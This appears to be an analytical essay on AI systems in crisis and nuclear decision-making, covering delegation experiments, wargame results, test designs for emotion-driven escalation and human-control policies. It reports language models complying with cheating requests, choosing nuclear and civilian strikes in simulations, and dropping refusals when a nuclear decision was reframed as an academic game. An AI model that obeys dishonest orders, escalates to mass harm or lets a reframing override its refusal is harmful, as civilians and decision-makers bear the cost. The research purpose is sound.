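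Using a machine can also change what its user wants. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports experiments with 1,225 volunteers, in which people cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove it themselves. The effect also appeared in an abstract game with no cars. The researchers think this happens because programming makes immediate selfish rewards less prominent. They had expected the opposite result, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019).

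By this reasoning, a cabinet that sets rules for a crisis in peacetime might choose more cooperative ones than it would under attack. But fairer rules do not necessarily lead to restraint. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, found that people who acted through an agent made fairer offers in the ultimatum game but were also more likely to reject unfair ones. In a longer negotiation against an unfair opponent, they reached fewer agreements. A government could similarly program its system to offer generous opening terms but tolerate no violations.

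The benefit may come from deciding in advance rather than from using an agent. In one of these experiments, people who decided in advance without an agent rejected unfair offers just as those with an agent did. A government could therefore get the same benefit from a written plan.

Delegation had a much worse effect when people could give vague orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it:

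| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid feeling dishonest when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. A leader who would hesitate to write "bomb the port" might find it easier to ask a machine to "restore deterrence" and approve what comes back. The experiment involved a few cents and no violence, so its numbers won't apply to military crises, but it gives a reason to make leaders state the actions they authorise, not only the result they want.

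These results may differ from those of the driving experiments because of the type of instruction, since de Melo and colleagues had people program specific choices. The difference may also come from the game. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation through delegation, but notes that earlier results are mixed and depend on context.

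### How a signature can lose its dread

A president who signs an order drafted by an AI system may feel less of the dread that might have stopped it, even though the decision is formally the president's. Much of that dread could come from work the system has taken over, such as choosing the targets, estimating the deaths and arguing with colleagues who object. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that bureaucracies act as "moral sleeping pills" because they hide the link between a person's action and its victims. An AI system that presents an attack on a city as one option in a ranked list could also hide that link.

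Delegating decisions to AI also removes people who might refuse. When participants in Köbis and colleagues' study asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents stayed honest, even though they were paid to comply. Language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Bans usually reduced the cheating without eliminating it, and a strongly worded ban on the specific type of cheating worked best.

If an order passes through four officers who each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If software that always complies replaces three of them, the chance falls to 10%, even though the president signs the order in both cases. Refusal isn't always desirable, because a government also needs its officers to carry out lawful orders, but anyone who automates a step should know that they may be removing a restraint.

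A common suggestion is to have officials write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is worth doing because it leaves a record of what the advice changed. It may not stop officials from deferring to the machine, though, because Holbrook's volunteers did so even after deciding for themselves first. A stronger safeguard would be to have a second team work on the same crisis without the machine and present its own options.

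### When the rival uses AI

In crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, faced a rival that used AI. They led a fictional Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with the rival, nuclear-armed Purple State. The organisers scripted Purple's moves, which escalated from pressure to limited strikes and then to attacks on Green's radars, satellites and airfields.

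One group of players received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that Purple had some. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, their choice of targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. In the last round, however, the group without the estimate chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. Some argued that they had to escalate in order to de-escalate.

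The lack of other differences is weak evidence that AI is harmless in a crisis. Each group had only about 15 people, so the study could reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if it was about as large as 50% versus 93%. Every player also faced a rival with AI, so the games don't provide evidence of how players would have treated a rival without it. CSIS acknowledges both limits.

If uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive, governments have a reason to disclose how they use their own. But a government that reveals that its system always recommends restraint may encourage rivals to challenge it. To avoid this, the government could disclose who makes decisions and what the system is not allowed to do, without revealing how far it would go in a negotiation.

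### A test that separates emotion from the game

To find out whether an emotion makes an agent escalate, researchers need to run the same crisis with different versions of the same model:

| Version of the agent | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| No added emotion | Gives the rate to compare with |
| Angry, fearful or desperate | Shows how each emotion changes the agent's choices |
| Steered in a random direction, equally strongly | Shows whether any disturbance has the same effect |
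| Given an unemotional instruction of the same length | Shows whether extra text has an effect by itself |

Researchers should induce each emotion through both prompting and steering, because the two methods have different weaknesses. They should also ask the agent to estimate the chance of an attack.

Half the games should have a deadline. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, shows how to vary it without changing the story. In his game, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack by anyone ends the game. Attacking a passive rival is the best outcome for an agent, followed by peace, mutual attack and being attacked while passive. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but only some agents knew this. Four models played 20 games in each version:

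| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, end unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, end unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents that could send messages, end unknown | 42.5% |
| Two agents that knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

Knowing which round was the last led to war every time, even though the threat to each side was no different. This supports the view that calculation can explain much of what happened in Payne's deadline games. A test of desperation therefore has to include deadlines both in games the agent is winning and in games it is losing.

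The effect of messages is harder to explain. Agents could not read a message until the round after it was sent, yet nearly all the wars in this version began in the first round. The agents must have held back before reading any messages, perhaps because they knew they would be able to talk. Crisis tests should include a message channel and record whether agents keep their promises.

Concessions also have to be worth making, which they rarely were in Payne's game. A better game would include a joint withdrawal that leaves both sides better off than war, and count civilian deaths in the score. The opponent could follow a script, as in the CSIS games, so that every agent faces the same provocations and offer of a way out. In later games, two unscripted agents could play each other, which would show whether one side's anger provokes the other's.

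Tests should record more than the highest level of escalation an agent reaches. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, scored the likely civilian casualties of attacks that three language models chose in 90 simulated conflicts. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, a change that a test with a single question would have missed. Llama 3.1 chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per game, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5, so the choice of model may matter as much as any emotion.

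Researchers should also treat refusals as findings. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's restraint under one framing is therefore poor evidence that it will show restraint under another.

Finally, people should play the same game with the same briefing, to show whether the model's decisions are closer to theirs in the fear condition than in the neutral condition.

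### How many games are enough?

Most of the published crisis studies are too small to detect a moderate effect of emotion. The number of games needed depends on how often the neutral agent uses nuclear weapons and how much the emotion changes that rate. These are the numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect:

| Neutral agent | Emotional agent | Games per version |
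|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 50% | 80% | About 40 |

Testing five versions of the agent (neutral, angry, fearful, desperate and randomly steered), each with and without a deadline, would take about 4,300 games at 430 per condition. Payne's games averaged just under 16 turns, so this would be about 67,000 turns. That is feasible with a language model, since Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers for their nuclear benchmark. Comparing three emotions with the neutral version makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this raises the number of games per condition to about 580.

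The crisis should be one in which neutral agents escalate in some games but not nearly all, so that emotion can raise or lower the rate. In Payne's tournament, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. If neutral agents already do so that often, anger can't raise the rate much. The games should also use several scenarios, because 430 runs of one scenario only show how agents behave in that scenario. Researchers should treat each game, not each turn, as one observation, since what happens on one turn affects the next.

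An agent that never uses nuclear weapons in 21 test games could still have a true rate of about 13% per game, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 21 games without a strike (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1% after 300 games without a strike, and about 0.1% after 3,000. Even 0.1% per crisis might be too high for a nuclear power, and these limits apply to real crises only if those crises resemble the tests.

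Researchers can't recruit experts for thousands of games, and Lamparth and colleagues had only 21 teams. But a small human group could still show whether models use nuclear weapons more often than people do, which is the most basic question about Payne's results. If models use them in 95% of games and people in 60%, fewer than 30 games with each would probably be enough to detect the difference.

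### Rules on human control

Official commitments are clearest about the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year in a working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

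Congress made a related statement of policy in the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Under it, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. A posture review is also only a statement of policy, which a later administration can replace.

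For other weapons, the main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't set one level for every weapon. Because the directive covers weapon systems, its main requirements don't apply to a language model that only writes advice.

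Advisory systems can greatly influence decisions without breaking any of these rules. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a US programme in which language models are meant to draft operational plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames. A commander who approves one of these plans is still formally in control, even if the system has left out the option that would have ended the crisis.

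The 2022 commitments cover the advice a president receives, because they include the word "informing". But an analyst who approves a model's summary after a quick look might count as the human in the loop. None of the texts requires the president to know which options a model wrote, or developers to test how the model behaves when its briefing is frightening or its country is losing.

A rival would also have trouble checking such promises. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with telling apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that a language model won't recommend escalation, or that the person who approves its advice has thought about it.
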